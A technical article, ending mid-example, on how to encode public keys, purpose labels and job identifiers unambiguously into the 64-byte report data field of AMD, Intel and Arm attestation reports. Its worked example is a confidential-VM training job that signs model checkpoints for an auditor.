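# Encoding Public Keys and Context into the 64-Byte Report Data Field of Attestation Reports

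## The 64-byte field and what a signed report says about it

Report data is a 64-byte field in the signed statements that some server processors issue about the software running on them. The software chooses the 64 bytes, the processor copies them into the statement unchanged, and the signature covers them with the rest of the statement. The field is mainly used to tie a cryptographic key to a particular piece of code, so that someone with no access to the machine can check a signature made with that key and connect it to that code. AMD, Intel and Arm all define such a field, but none of them specifies what the bytes mean, so the people who write the software and those who check its statements have to agree on that.

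### Hashes, keys, signatures and nonces

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short, fixed-length string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for SHA-256 and 48 for SHA-384. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash can therefore stand in for a file of many gigabytes, provided the person checking has the file to hash again. Publishing the hash of some data, so that others can detect any later change to the data, is called a commitment.

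A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one bit of the message changes. A successful check shows only that a holder of the private key signed the message. To identify the holder, the checker needs something that connects the public key to a person, a company or, in attestation, a piece of code. Websites use a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the checker already trusts.

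A nonce is a value used once. Someone who wants a fresh answer sends a random nonce and requires the signed answer to contain it, which rules out a replay of an older answer.

### Confidential virtual machines and measurements

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software. A cloud provider runs many VMs on one physical server under a control program called the hypervisor, which can normally read and change anything inside them. A confidential VM is one whose memory and processor state the hardware protects from the host, including the hypervisor. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). TDX's designers assume an adversary who may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the peripheral devices (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, *Intel TDX Demystified*, 2024). The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that only it has. The customer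 still has to trust Intel and all the software inside the VM, and the host can always refuse to run the VM.

Encryption does not tell the customer which software started. The host loads the VM's first memory pages and could load altered ones, so the hardware hashes the pages as they arrive. On AMD's equivalent of TDX, called SEV-SNP, the processor keeps a running value that Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, writes in slightly simplified form as

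LD := Hash(LD || Page || Metadata)

where || means joining byte strings end to end. The last value of LD is the measurement. TDX computes a SHA-384 measurement in much the same way, according to Intel (2025), taking the contents of pages in chunks of 256 bytes together with their addresses.

The measurement covers only what the host loaded at launch. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the measurement in Contrast, a product for running containers in confidential VMs, is a digest of the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. It does not cover a program that the VM downloads after booting, unless the measured code checks the program's hash before running it. TDX partly remedies this with four run-time registers that software inside the VM can extend but not reset. Adding a value x to register i replaces its contents with SHA384(RTMR[i] || x).

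An attestation report is a statement signed with keys that the hardware holds. It contains the measurement, the VM's configuration, the processor's firmware versions and the 64 bytes of report data. The party that checks the report is called the verifier.

### A training job that signs its checkpoints

Suppose a company trains a language model on rented servers, in a confidential VM with several GPUs attached. Every few hours, the training job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. An outside auditor has read the training code and will later want to know whether that code produced a given checkpoint.

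When the job starts, it generates a key pair inside the VM. It hashes the public key, asks the processor for an attestation report with the hash in report data, and publishes the report together with the public key. From then on it signs each checkpoint with the private key, which stays in the VM's protected memory. The auditor ends up holding a checkpoint, its signature, the public key and the report. (Each GPU can issue a signed report of its own, into which the job can put a 32-byte nonce.)

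Without the report, the signatures would be of little use to the auditor, because anyone can generate a key pair and sign files with it. The arrangement depends on the report's 64-byte field.

### One report, from request to check

On an AMD machine, for example, the job fills the field with the 32-byte SHA-256 hash of its public key followed by 32 zero bytes. Linux offers a common interface to the report functions of different processors, in which a program writes its bytes to one file and reads the finished report from another. According to the kernel documentation, the interface accepts up to 64 bytes of any content. The documentation recommends including a nonce to protect against replay, but the interface does not require one.

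The kernel puts the bytes into a request to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor whose firmware produces the reports. The request passes through the hypervisor, which the design treats as hostile, so the VM numbers each message and encrypts it with a key that the firmware placed in the VM's memory at launch. The hypervisor can fail to deliver the request but cannot read it, and the firmware detects any alteration.

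The firmware then assembles the report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the layout and states that the firmware "does not interpret" the report data. This field occupies bytes 80 to 143, and the 48-byte measurement starts at byte 144. The signature covers the first 672 bytes of the 1,184-byte report, including both fields, so combining the report data from one VM's report with the measurement from another's would invalidate the signature.

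The signing key is usually the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the processor derives from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. AMD certifies this key through an intermediate certificate that chains to AMD's root. A platform setting can make the firmware write zeros in place of the signature, and a verifier has to reject such a report as unsigned.

The auditor first checks the certificates from AMD's root down to the VCEK, and the VCEK's signature on the report. The auditor then compares the measurement with one computed from the reviewed code. Powell pairs the other fields with similar questions, such as whether this firmware fixes the vulnerabilities the customer cares about, or whether the policy is the expected one. The policy matters because it includes a bit that permits debugging. TDX also has a debug mode, in which the host can read the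 VM's private memory. A key generated in that mode would not be secret, even though the report's signature would be valid. Last, the auditor hashes the published public key, appends 32 zeros and compares the result with report data. If they match, the auditor uses that public key to verify the checkpoint's signature.

AMD also lets the host request a report on a VM. For these reports, the firmware fills report data with zeros and sets the field for the requester's privilege level to 0xffffffff, so the host cannot use them to attach bytes it chooses to the VM's measurement.

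### The field on four platforms

Intel's TDX splits the signing into two stages. First, software in the VM passes a REPORTDATA value to a function of the TDX module, the Intel-signed code that manages these VMs. The function returns a structure that contains REPORTDATA and a message authentication code, a tag that only a holder of the same secret key can make or check. Intel designed that key to be accessible only to the CPU, so no one on another machine can check the tag. A separate component must therefore check the structure and turn it into a Quote, Intel's name for the signed form that a remote verifier can read, which also contains REPORTDATA. That component is often an enclave, a small protected program built on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects parts of a single application instead of a whole VM.

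*EAT profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024), a draft by Microsoft and Intel engineers, defines the TDX field as a byte array of length 64. The SGX field is the same size. According to the manual for Intel's quote library, Intel's own verification enclave fills the SGX field with a SHA-256 hash followed by 32 zero bytes.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) calls its confidential VMs realms and its report data field a challenge. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026) describes the challenge as a value from the caller that shows the token is fresh, and requires it to be exactly 64 bytes long. The token has two parts, one about the realm and one about the platform underneath. In the reference design, a Realm Attestation Key signs the realm part, and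 the platform part contains the hash of that key's public half in its own nonce field, which may be 32, 48 or 64 bytes long. Arm thus does internally what the training job does, putting a key hash in a field made for challenges. The specification requires every verifier to check that the two parts match.

| Platform | Protected environment | Field | Size | Size stated by | Key behind the remotely checkable signature |
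|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Confidential VM | REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes | AMD | VCEK, or an alternative key loaded into the firmware |
| Intel TDX | Trust domain (confidential VM) | REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Kostal and colleagues | Certified Quote signing key |
| Intel SGX | Enclave | REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Intel | Certified Quote signing key |
| Arm CCA | Realm | Realm challenge | 64 bytes | Frost and colleagues | Realm Attestation Key, bound to the platform's key |

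Because the field is the same size on all four platforms, one convention can cover them all, but the verifier's other work still differs from platform to platform. Even a correct Quote leaves the verifier with a decision to make. Intel's library can return eight results that do not reject the Quote outright, and only one of them is a plain "OK". The others indicate, for instance, that firmware is out of date or that a configuration needs changing.

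### What the signature establishes

If the signature, the certificates and the measurement all check out, the verifier knows that some software inside an environment with this measurement requested a report containing these 64 bytes. This conclusion also depends on the manufacturer's signing keys being safe and the hardware protection holding. Cheng and colleagues note that fault injection and side-channel attacks, such as power analysis, are outside TDX's threat model.

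On most platforms, a signed report shows only that some software supplied the 64 bytes. AMD's SEV-SNP reports are slightly more specific because SEV-SNP divides a VM into four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. Software can request a report for its own level or a less privileged one, so a report marked 0 must have come from level 0, while a report marked 3 could have come from any level. The report does not identify which program within a level requested it. On Linux, if two programs use the same report files, one can overwrite the other's 64 bytes before the other has read its report. The kernel counts writes so that programs can detect this, and a program can avoid the problem by creating its own report directory.

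The signature also does not establish what the bytes mean. Kostal and colleagues list a nonce, a public key and a hash of a larger block of data as possible contents, and print two sample tokens, one from Intel's verification service and one from Microsoft's. In both, the report data consists of 32 bytes that look random and 32 zero bytes. The random-looking bytes could be the hash of a key, the hash of a configuration file or a nonce, and nothing in the field shows which.

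The software that requested the report may have received the bytes over the network and passed them on. This is harmless if the bytes are a nonce but dangerous if the verifier treats them as a key. Contrast avoids passing bytes through unchanged by filling the field with a digest of the relying party's nonce and the public key that the VM uses for encrypted connections. A family of methods called RA-TLS puts the report itself in the certificate for such a connection.

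A report cannot by itself prove that the training job controls a private key, and assuming that it can is the misreading that matters most for the job. Phala, which sells hosting in confidential VMs, describes the field in its documentation as a place to put a public key in order to "prove you control the private key". But public keys are public, so software in the VM could put the hash of the auditor's own key into report data and get back a report that passes every check. A signature made with the private key, such as the one on the first signed checkpoint, shows that someone holds that key. To conclude that the holder is the job inside the VM, the auditor has to rely on the reviewed code. That code must generate the key pair itself, keep the private key in protected memory, and prevent other software in the VM from having a different hash placed in the same position. The measurement lets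 the auditor apply the findings of the code review to the machine that ran the code.

AMD's report format also has no field for the time, so an old report verifies as well as a new one until the verifier rejects its firmware version or its certificates. Only a nonce from the verifier can show when a report was made, and an auditor who first hears of the training run months later cannot have supplied one at the start. AMD does include a report identifier that stays the same for the life of a VM instance. If the job is still running, the auditor can ask for a second report with a fresh nonce and check whether the two identifiers match.

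## Turning a public key into bytes to be hashed

The training job that signs its checkpoints fills report data with the SHA-256 hash of its public key, plus 32 zero bytes. A hash function takes bytes as input, but a public key is a mathematical object, such as a point on a curve, that software can encode as bytes in several ways. The job's programmers have to pick one encoding, and the auditor has to hash exactly the same bytes.

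### Which keys fit in the field

P-256 is an elliptic curve that many websites use for the keys in their certificates. A P-256 public key is a point on the curve with two 32-byte coordinates, X and Y. The usual encoding puts a byte with the value 4 before the coordinates to mark the point as uncompressed. That makes 65 bytes, one more than report data can hold. Without the extra byte, the coordinates fill all 64 bytes and leave no room for a nonce. Post-quantum keys are far larger. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* specifies ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST expects to withstand large quantum computers. A public key for ML-DSA-65, its middle strength, takes 1,952 bytes.

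Hashing reduces any of these keys to 32 bytes, and the auditor takes the key itself from the copy published with the report.

Ed25519, a signature scheme common in software signing, has 32-byte public keys, so the job could copy one directly into the first half of report data. Anyone with the report would then also have the key, the job and the verifier would not have to agree on a hash function, and the second half would stay free for a nonce. This is a reasonable design for a company that writes both the job and the verifier and will never use another kind of key.

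Putting a raw 32-byte key in the field works less well once a company wants a second algorithm. ML-DSA keys are too long for the field, so it would hold a hash instead, and a 32-byte hash looks just like a 32-byte key. Hashing only the keys that are too long creates the same ambiguity. Phala's programming kit passes up to 64 bytes into the field unchanged and raises an error on anything longer, which the programmer must first hash with SHA-256. The bare coordinates of a P-256 key therefore go in unchanged, while the 65-byte form of the same key goes in as a hash. Hashing every key, including short ones, is better for a format that has to last.

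### One key in several forms

Josefsson and Schaad (2018), in *Algorithm Identifiers for Ed25519, Ed448, X25519, and X448*, print an example Ed25519 key whose 32 raw bytes begin with 19 BF 44 09 and end with 66 E1, in hexadecimal. Certificates do not carry those bytes alone. They use a structure called SubjectPublicKeyInfo (SPKI), which consists of an identifier of the algorithm followed by the key. Under DER, the set of rules for writing such structures as bytes, the example key becomes

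30 2A 30 05 06 03 2B 65 70 03 21 00 19 BF 44 09 … 66 E1

The first two bytes mark a sequence of 42 more. The next seven contain the algorithm identifier, 1.3.101.112, which stands for Ed25519, and the three after that introduce the key.

PEM text is the same structure in base64, which represents bytes as printable characters, between a BEGIN line and an END line. A JSON key, or JWK, is a short text with named members such as "kty" for the key type and "x" for the key's value. The lengths below assume that every line of the PEM text has a one-byte line ending and that the JSON key has no spaces or optional members.

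| Form | Contents | P-256 | Ed25519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare coordinates | X, Y | 64 bytes | none |
| Uncompressed point | Byte 4, X, Y | 65 bytes | none |
| Compressed point | Byte 2 or 3, X | 33 bytes | none |
| Raw key | The scheme's own byte string | none | 32 bytes |
| SPKI | Algorithm identifier and key, in DER | 91 bytes | 44 bytes |
| PEM text | SPKI in base64, with BEGIN and END lines | 178 bytes | 113 bytes |
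| JSON key | Key type, curve and value as text | 126 bytes | 79 bytes |

The compressed point leaves out Y because the curve equation allows only two values of Y for each X, and the first byte shows which one to compute.

SHA-256 returns unrelated values for different encodings of the same key. If the job hashes the PEM text and the auditor hashes the SPKI, the comparison fails even though the key and report are genuine, and the auditor cannot tell this failure from an attack. Whitespace also changes the hash. Windows line endings lengthen the P-256 PEM text from 178 bytes to 182, and a JSON key may have a space after each colon. An auditor who tried every known form and accepted the first match would also admit forms that carry no algorithm identifier.

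Even the SPKI has had more than one byte form for the same key. In 2016 Jesse Wilson described a certificate to an internet standards mailing list. Its key was on a standard curve, which older versions of Android wrote out with all its parameters and newer versions wrote as a name, so the two SPKIs had different bytes. This mattered for pinning, in which an app or browser stores the hash of a server's SPKI and refuses any other key. Smith (2016), in *HPKP & different encodings of the same public key*, replied that only the named form is valid, that verifiers should reject the other, and that software should not decode and re-encode a key to compute a hash.

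Smith also said that each SPKI has only one valid encoding. This is not quite true for P-256, because the certificate standard for elliptic curves allows an SPKI to contain the compressed point, which makes it 59 bytes long instead of 91. A convention that hashes the SPKI must still specify which form of the point to use.

Alternatively, the job can publish the exact bytes it hashed. The auditor hashes them, compares the result with report data, and only then reads the key from those bytes. Microsoft does this for confidential VMs on Azure. A Microsoft software layer beneath the customer's operating system creates a JSON text containing two RSA keys, part of the VM's configuration and 64 bytes that the customer chooses, and puts the text's hash into report data. The text comes directly after the hardware report, so a verifier does not have to guess its spacing or the order of its members.

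IETF's *JSON Web Key (JWK) Thumbprint* specifies which members of a JSON key go into the hash and in what order, so each side can build the same text from the key and hash it. The hash leaves out optional members, including the one that records whether a key is for signing or encryption.

### Two algorithms with keys of the same length

A verifier can also make the opposite error and mistake one kind of key for another. X25519, a method for two parties to agree on a secret for encryption, uses the same underlying curve as Ed25519, and its public keys are also 32 bytes long. If report data contains the hash of a raw 32-byte key, neither the hash nor the key shows which algorithm the job meant. A verifier looking for an X25519 key would accept the job's Ed25519 signing key, and X25519 software accepts practically any 32 bytes without an error.

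With these two algorithms, the likely result is a failure rather than a break-in. Josefsson and Schaad point out that each computes the public key from the private key differently, so the same public key cannot serve both. If someone encrypted a secret to the job's signing key, not even the job could decrypt it.

Other confusions are more dangerous. In a 2011 post on pinning, ImperialViolet (2011), a security blog, warned of "misinterpretation attacks" on hashes of the bare key, with a Diffie-Hellman key as the example. In that scheme the public key is

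y = g^x mod p

where x is the private key and g and p are public parameters. If the hash covers only y, an attacker can present the genuine y with parameters of the attacker's own choosing. Setting g equal to y makes the private key 1, since y^1 = y, and the attacker can then compute every secret that a client agrees on with that key. The same trick works against elliptic-curve signatures if the verifying software accepts a curve with its parameters written out, like those in the old Android encoding. The attacker declares the genuine public key to be the curve's base point, and can then sign with the private key 1.

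### Hashing the SPKI or adding a tag

Hashing the SPKI removes most of this ambiguity, because the hash then covers the algorithm identifier and any parameters. For the same 32 key bytes, the 44-byte SPKIs for Ed25519 and X25519 differ in one byte, which is 0x70 for Ed25519 and 0x6E for X25519. Common cryptographic libraries can write an SPKI, and the method extends to new algorithms. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2025) sets the conventions for ML-DSA in certificates, so a job that moved from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-65 could still hash the SPKI, which would grow to 1,974 bytes.

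For some key types, however, the SPKI identifies the key but does not specify its use. The usual identifier for P-256 keys covers both signatures and key agreement, and the usual one for RSA keys covers both signatures and encryption. The optional members in Microsoft's JSON text therefore matter, because they mark one RSA key with "sign" and the other with "encrypt".

Alternatively, the job could hash an explicit tag followed by the key, such as the text "ed25519" followed by the 32 raw bytes. The tag could also be a one-byte code from a published list. An entry in the list can specify the algorithm, curve, hash and encoding, for example "ECDSA signatures on P-256 with SHA-256, uncompressed point". The verifier needs no DER software, but the list is specific to the parties who use it, and they have to keep their copies in sync. They also need a way to show where the tag ends and the key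 begins, such as a length prefix.

A tag helps only if the hash covers it. Microsoft's structure has a field before the JSON text for the hash algorithm (1 for SHA-256, 2 for SHA-384, 3 for SHA-512). The hash does not cover that field, so anyone who handles the structure can change it. Changing it only makes the check fail, because the verifier then computes a different hash from the same text. An unprotected field for the key's algorithm would be a weakness, because an attacker could change how the verifier interprets the key without changing the key or its hash.

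For Ed25519 or ML-DSA, hashing the SPKI is the simpler choice. For P-256 and RSA, the job should add a tag for the exact signature scheme, which it can put in front of the SPKI before hashing both together.

### A draft standard that carries the whole key

Both sides must agree on the exact bytes of a public key because they hash it, and a format with room for the whole key can avoid this. An Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed set of claims about a device or protected environment, in a format defined by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*, Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) propose a token that contains the entire public key in a claim called "cnf", a nonce from the verifier, and a new claim called "key-attributes". The IETF listed the proposal as an individual draft in June 2026, a status that carries no endorsement,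 and the August 2026 version may still change.

The key-attributes claim describes how the environment protects the private key. It must contain at least one of five entries, whose meanings come from Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*, a draft for devices that store keys:

- "extractable" indicates whether the key can leave the device;
- "never-extractable" indicates whether that has been impossible for the key's whole life;
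- "sensitive" indicates that the key cannot leave in readable form;
- "local" indicates whether the device generated the key or imported it;
- "purpose" lists permitted operations, such as signing, decrypting or deriving other keys.

A 64-byte field with only a hash of the key contains none of this information, so the training job's auditor has to rely on the code review. Even the purpose entry is general, because permission to sign covers both checkpoints and login messages.

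The verifier checks the token's signature, the attributes and the nonce, and then compares the key in the token with the key the other party is using. That party must also prove it holds the private key, either by completing a TLS connection or by signing a certificate request. Reddy and colleagues describe an attack that this comparison stops. An attacker generates K_bad outside any protected environment, signs a certificate request with it, and attaches a genuine token for K_good. The signatures on the request and the token are both valid, but the keys differ, so the comparison fails.

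For that check, Reddy and colleagues require verifiers to compare the keys' parameters, not their encodings. RSA keys match if their moduli and exponents match, and elliptic-curve keys match if their curves and coordinates match after the verifier expands any compressed points. Comparing parameters would avoid the Android problem. A verifier with only a hash cannot do this because it cannot recover the parameters from the hash, so a convention for report data must specify the exact bytes of the encoding. Fiset and colleagues specify the DER form of the SPKI.

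Reddy and colleagues also criticise the training job's approach. Software can collect a key and its attributes into a set of claims, hash the set, and submit the hash as a challenge to an existing attestation interface. A process inside the protected environment could do this for an untrusted caller outside it, and the hardware would then sign a commitment to claims that nothing inside had checked. They propose having the attestation key sign the claims directly.

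The objection is sound, but a program that uses the SEV-SNP report alone cannot apply the remedy, because the report's fixed layout has no place for a key or its attributes. Reddy and colleagues also allow a split design, in which the platform's token attests a second key and that key signs the claims about other keys. On SEV-SNP, the second key would itself have to enter the report through report data. So the defence against a process that forwards other people's claims is still the auditor's review of the measured code.

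### Choosing the hash and filling the field

SHA-256 leaves 32 of the 64 bytes empty, SHA-384 leaves 16, and SHA-512 leaves none. Zero bytes usually fill the rest.

SHA-256 is strong enough for most keys. Breaking an Ed25519 or P-256 key takes about 2^128 operations on a conventional computer, about as many as finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A designer who uses ML-DSA-65 for its higher security level may prefer SHA-384 so that the hash is not weaker than the key. SHA-512 fills the whole field, which leaves no padding to check but no room for other data, and its output does not fit in a 32-byte GPU nonce.

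A hash can be truncated if both sides agree on which bytes to keep. Despite the similar names, the 32-byte output of the standard function SHA-512/256 differs from the first 32 bytes of a SHA-512 hash, because the two functions start from different constants.

Another mistake is to submit the hash as hexadecimal text when the convention calls for raw bytes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long but takes 64 characters in hexadecimal, so the text fills the report data field exactly and the program gets no error. The verifier then finds digits and letters where it expected the hash followed by zeros.

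The verifier should build all 64 expected bytes, including the padding, and compare them with all 64 in the report. Microsoft describes a narrower check in its Azure Attestation service, which compares the SHA-256 hash of the accompanying data with the "lower 32 bytes" of report data. A verifier that ignores the other half can accept a report that the code made for a different purpose. Suppose the training job also answers status requests by putting a caller's 32-byte challenge in the first half of report data and a hash of its current state in the second. An attacker can send the hash of their own public key as the challenge and get back a genuine report whose first 32 bytes of report data match that hash. A verifier that compares only those bytes accepts the attacker's key, while one that also requires 32 zero bytes in the second half rejects it. This protection works only if the same code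 never produces another kind of report whose report data ends in those zeros, so the hash input also needs a label for its purpose.

Comparison code can also shorten the check by accident. If a function compares only as many bytes as its caller supplies, an empty expected value matches every report. String functions in C treat a zero byte as the end of the data, and about one SHA-256 hash in eight contains a zero byte.

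### Collisions and second preimages

To pass off another key as the attested one, an attacker needs a different input with the same hash. If the job generated its key inside the VM and hashed it alone, the attacker has to match a hash that is already fixed. This is called finding a second preimage, and it takes about 2^n attempts for an n-bit hash. An attacker who can influence both inputs needs only a collision, which is any two inputs with the same hash. Finding one takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attempts.

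| Hash in report data | Bytes | Zero bytes to add | Collision | Second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, cut to 16 bytes | 16 | 48 | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| SHA-256 | 32 | 32 | 2^128 | 2^256 |
| SHA-384 | 48 | 16 | 2^192 | 2^384 |
| SHA-512 | 64 | 0 | 2^256 | 2^512 |

At 10^21 hashes a second, roughly the rate the whole Bitcoin network reached in 2025, 2^64 attempts take about a fiftieth of a second and 2^128 take about 11 billion years. A full SHA-256 hash is therefore safe against both collisions and second preimages. A 16-byte hash is safe only if nobody can influence both inputs, and its margin shrinks when an attacker can succeed by matching any one of many reports. With a million reports, finding a second preimage takes about 2^108 attempts instead of 2^128.

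In the training example, the company might influence both inputs. The auditor does not simply trust the company, which supplies much of what the job might commit to along with the key, such as a description of the run. The company could prepare two descriptions with the same hash, have the job commit to the harmless one, and later present the other.

This is harder if the job generates a random key after the company has submitted its description, and the key comes first in the hash input. The company then cannot prepare a collision in advance, because it does not know how the input will begin. A random key does not help in the same way if the description comes first. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so two descriptions of equal length that produce the same internal state at the end of a block will give the same hash, whatever key follows them. Finding such a pair takes about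 2^128 attempts, even if the job later cuts the output to 16 bytes. If the key comes first but the company can still change the description after seeing the key, it can search for a collision in the number of attempts given in the table, which is only 2^64 for a 16-byte hash.

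## Adding a purpose label and job identifiers without ambiguity

The hash of an SPKI identifies a key and its algorithm, but a training job may have several keys. Suppose it signs checkpoints with one Ed25519 key and logs in to the company's storage server with another. If the job requests a report for each key and uses the plain SPKI hash both times, the two reports have the same measurement and the same layout, 32 random-looking bytes followed by 32 zeros. An auditor could then accept the login key as the checkpoint key. In many login protocols, the client signs a value that the server picks, so whoever runs the storage server could get the login key's signature on the hash of any file, and the auditor would accept it as a checkpoint signature.

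### Domain separation

The remedy is to hash a label stating the key's purpose along with the key, a technique called domain separation. *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (Kelsey, Chang and Perlner, 2016), a NIST publication, defines it as dividing a function's possible inputs among applications so that no input belongs to more than one. Its example is a user who computes fingerprints of public keys and also hashes emails before signing them. If the user adds the text "key fingerprint" to the first computation and "email signature" to the second, an attacker cannot in practice find an email whose hash equals the fingerprint of a key.

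For an attested key, the general form is

report data = H(label, version, purpose, algorithm, key, job identifier, nonce)

The label is a fixed string that no other system is likely to use. A company can make it unique by starting it with a domain name it owns. The version changes whenever the list of fields or their encoding changes. The purpose might be "checkpoint-signing" or "storage-login". The algorithm is the tag for the exact signature scheme, and the key is the SPKI. If no verifier has supplied a nonce, for example because the auditor first hears of the run months later, the nonce is an empty string.

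The auditor needs every field's value to recompute the hash, so the company publishes the fields with the report. The company handles these values, and only the hash protects them. The auditor's program should therefore fill in the label, version and purpose itself and take only the other fields from the company. A program that reads the purpose from the published fields and checks only that the hash matches would accept the login key's report, because the hash in that report matches the fields published with it.

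The measured code has to build the hash input from its parts and compute the hash itself. If a service in the VM instead copies any 64 bytes from a caller into report data, the caller can compute a correctly labelled hash for its own key. Phala's dstack, which runs containers in confidential VMs, builds the input in measured code for the keys in its TLS certificates. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), the code that requests such a report passes the public key to a function along with a content type reserved for certificates.

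### Why joining the fields fails

The commas in H(label, version, …) hide a decision, because a hash function takes a single string of bytes. The obvious approach is to write the fields one after another. Suppose the job includes its name and the training step at which it started, since a job that restarts after a crash gets a new VM and a new key. Job "run-1" starting at step "23" gives

"run-1" || "23" = "run-123"

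and job "run-12" starting at step "3" gives

"run-12" || "3" = "run-123"

The company can take a genuine report from the first job and publish it as a report from the second. A stronger hash function would not prevent this, because the two inputs are the same bytes and the company does not need to find a collision.

The label has the same problem. If one system uses the label "train" and another uses "training", then "train" followed by a field that begins with "ing" produces the same bytes as "training" followed by the rest of that field. An SPKI is safer because its opening bytes encode its length, so a reader can tell where it ends. A raw key doesn't include its length, so a system that accepts both 32-byte and 33-byte keys could confuse the last byte of a long key with the first byte of the next field.

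Programmers often put a separator between fields, as in "run-1|23". This works as long as the separator cannot occur inside a field. If names may contain a vertical bar, "run-1|2|3" could mean job "run-1|2" at step "3" or job "run-1" at step "2|3". Raw keys and hashes can contain any byte, so no separator is safe with them unless the encoder first escapes each occurrence of the separator inside the fields.

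### A report check in the Lit SDK

Lit Protocol's *sev_snp.rs* is a published example. Lit Protocol is a key-management network, and the file is part of a software kit that lets clients check SEV-SNP reports from its servers. The checking function receives a challenge, a map of named values, and a list of signatures. It computes a SHA-512 hash over

"noonce" || challenge || "data" || name 1 || value 1 || name 2 || value 2 || … 

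with the names in sorted order. If there are signatures, it appends the word "signatures" and then each signature. It compares the result with all 64 bytes of report data, so it does not have the weakness of a check on half the field. It also labels the parts, but it does not hash any lengths or the number of entries.

The map {"a": "bc"} and the map {"ab": "c"} therefore both contribute "abc" and pass the same check. Similarly, {"a": "b", "c": "d"} and {"a": "bcd"} both contribute "abcd", even though they have different numbers of entries. A value that ends in the word "signatures" and some further bytes can't be distinguished from a shorter value followed by a real signature.

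Whether an attacker can use this depends on what the map contains. Take an invented map with two entries, "job" for a name that the company chooses and "key" for the public key K that the measured code generates. The company makes its own key K_bad outside the VM and submits a job name consisting of "run-1key", then K_bad, then "note". The honest code hashes

"job" || "run-1key" || K_bad || "note" || "key" || K

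The company then gives the auditor a different map with three entries, in which "job" is "run-1", "key" is K_bad, and "note" is the word "key" followed by K. The names are in sorted order and the bytes are the same, so the hash matches. An auditor's program that looks up "key" and ignores the unfamiliar "note" trusts K_bad.

This attack works only if the company can choose one of the values before the VM requests the report, the company controls the map that the auditor receives, and the auditor's program accepts unexpected entries. The last condition is the easiest to remove. If the program requires exactly the entries "job" and "key" and a 32-byte key, the input can be read in only one way, because the key must be the last 32 bytes. This check makes up for the missing lengths, but every program that uses the function has to include it.

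Some tampering is possible even if the company chooses none of the values. Anyone who forwards the map can merge an entry into the one before it, so that {"job": "run-1", "stage": "test"} becomes {"job": "run-1stagetest"}. A verifier that treats a missing "stage" as production would then accept a test run. The challenge is less exposed because the verifier normally supplies it from its own memory, so nobody can move bytes into or out of it.

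Lit Protocol's current guide describes a different verifier, so the older function is an example of the pattern, not evidence of how the service works now.

### Encodings that keep the fields apart

The following table gives the bytes for the two jobs under several encodings. Quoted text stands for its own bytes, and the other bytes are in hexadecimal.

| Encoding | Job "run-1", step 23 | Job "run-12", step 3 |
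|---|---|---|
| Plain joining | "run-123" | "run-123" |
| One-byte lengths | 05 "run-1" 02 "23" | 06 "run-12" 01 "3" |
| Fixed widths of 8 and 4 bytes | "run-1" 00 00 00 00 00 00 17 | "run-12" 00 00 00 00 00 03 |
| CBOR array | 82 65 "run-1" 17 | 82 66 "run-12" 03 |
| JSON text | {"job":"run-1","step":23} | {"job":"run-12","step":3} |
| TupleHash input | 01 28 "run-1" 01 10 "23" 01 00 02 | 01 30 "run-12" 01 08 "3" 01 00 02 |

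With length prefixes, the encoder writes the length of each field before the field itself. A reader can then recover the fields in order from the start of the string, so no two sequences of fields give the same bytes. The encoder and the reader have to agree on the width and byte order of the prefix, and on whether it counts bits or bytes. If the prefix is too narrow to hold a field's length, the encoding can become ambiguous again. For example, an ML-DSA-65 key is 1,952 bytes long, and an encoder that keeps only the low byte of that length writes 160. A reader would take the first 160 bytes as the key and the rest as other fields. The encoder should stop with an error when a length doesn't fit in the prefix.

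Length prefixes on individual items do not mark where one list ends and another begins. Suppose the input contains a list of machines followed by a list of datasets. Machines "m1" and "m2" with dataset "d1" then encode to the same bytes as machine "m1" with datasets "m2" and "d1". The encoder can fix this by writing the number of items before each list.

Fixed-width fields don't need encoded lengths because a verifier can find each field by its position. They work well for numbers, nonces and hashes but poorly for names. An encoder that cuts names to eight bytes writes "run-2026" for both "run-2026-a" and "run-2026-b". If the encoder pads short names with zeros, it also has to forbid names that end in a zero byte. The job can avoid both problems by hashing each name and putting the 32-byte hash in the field.

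JSON and CBOR, a similar binary format, have named fields and software support in most languages, but neither gives every set of values a single encoding by default. JSON permits spaces and any order of members, and CBOR lets a length use more bytes than it needs, so 78 05 can replace the 65 in the table. Canonical forms of both remove these choices by prescribing the order of members, the shortest lengths and one way to write each number.

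Even if the bytes match exactly, two programs can read different values from them. Suppose the job's code pastes the company's job name into a JSON text without treating quotation marks specially, and the company submits a name that contains some. The result could be

{"purpose":"login","job":"run-1","purpose":"checkpoint"}

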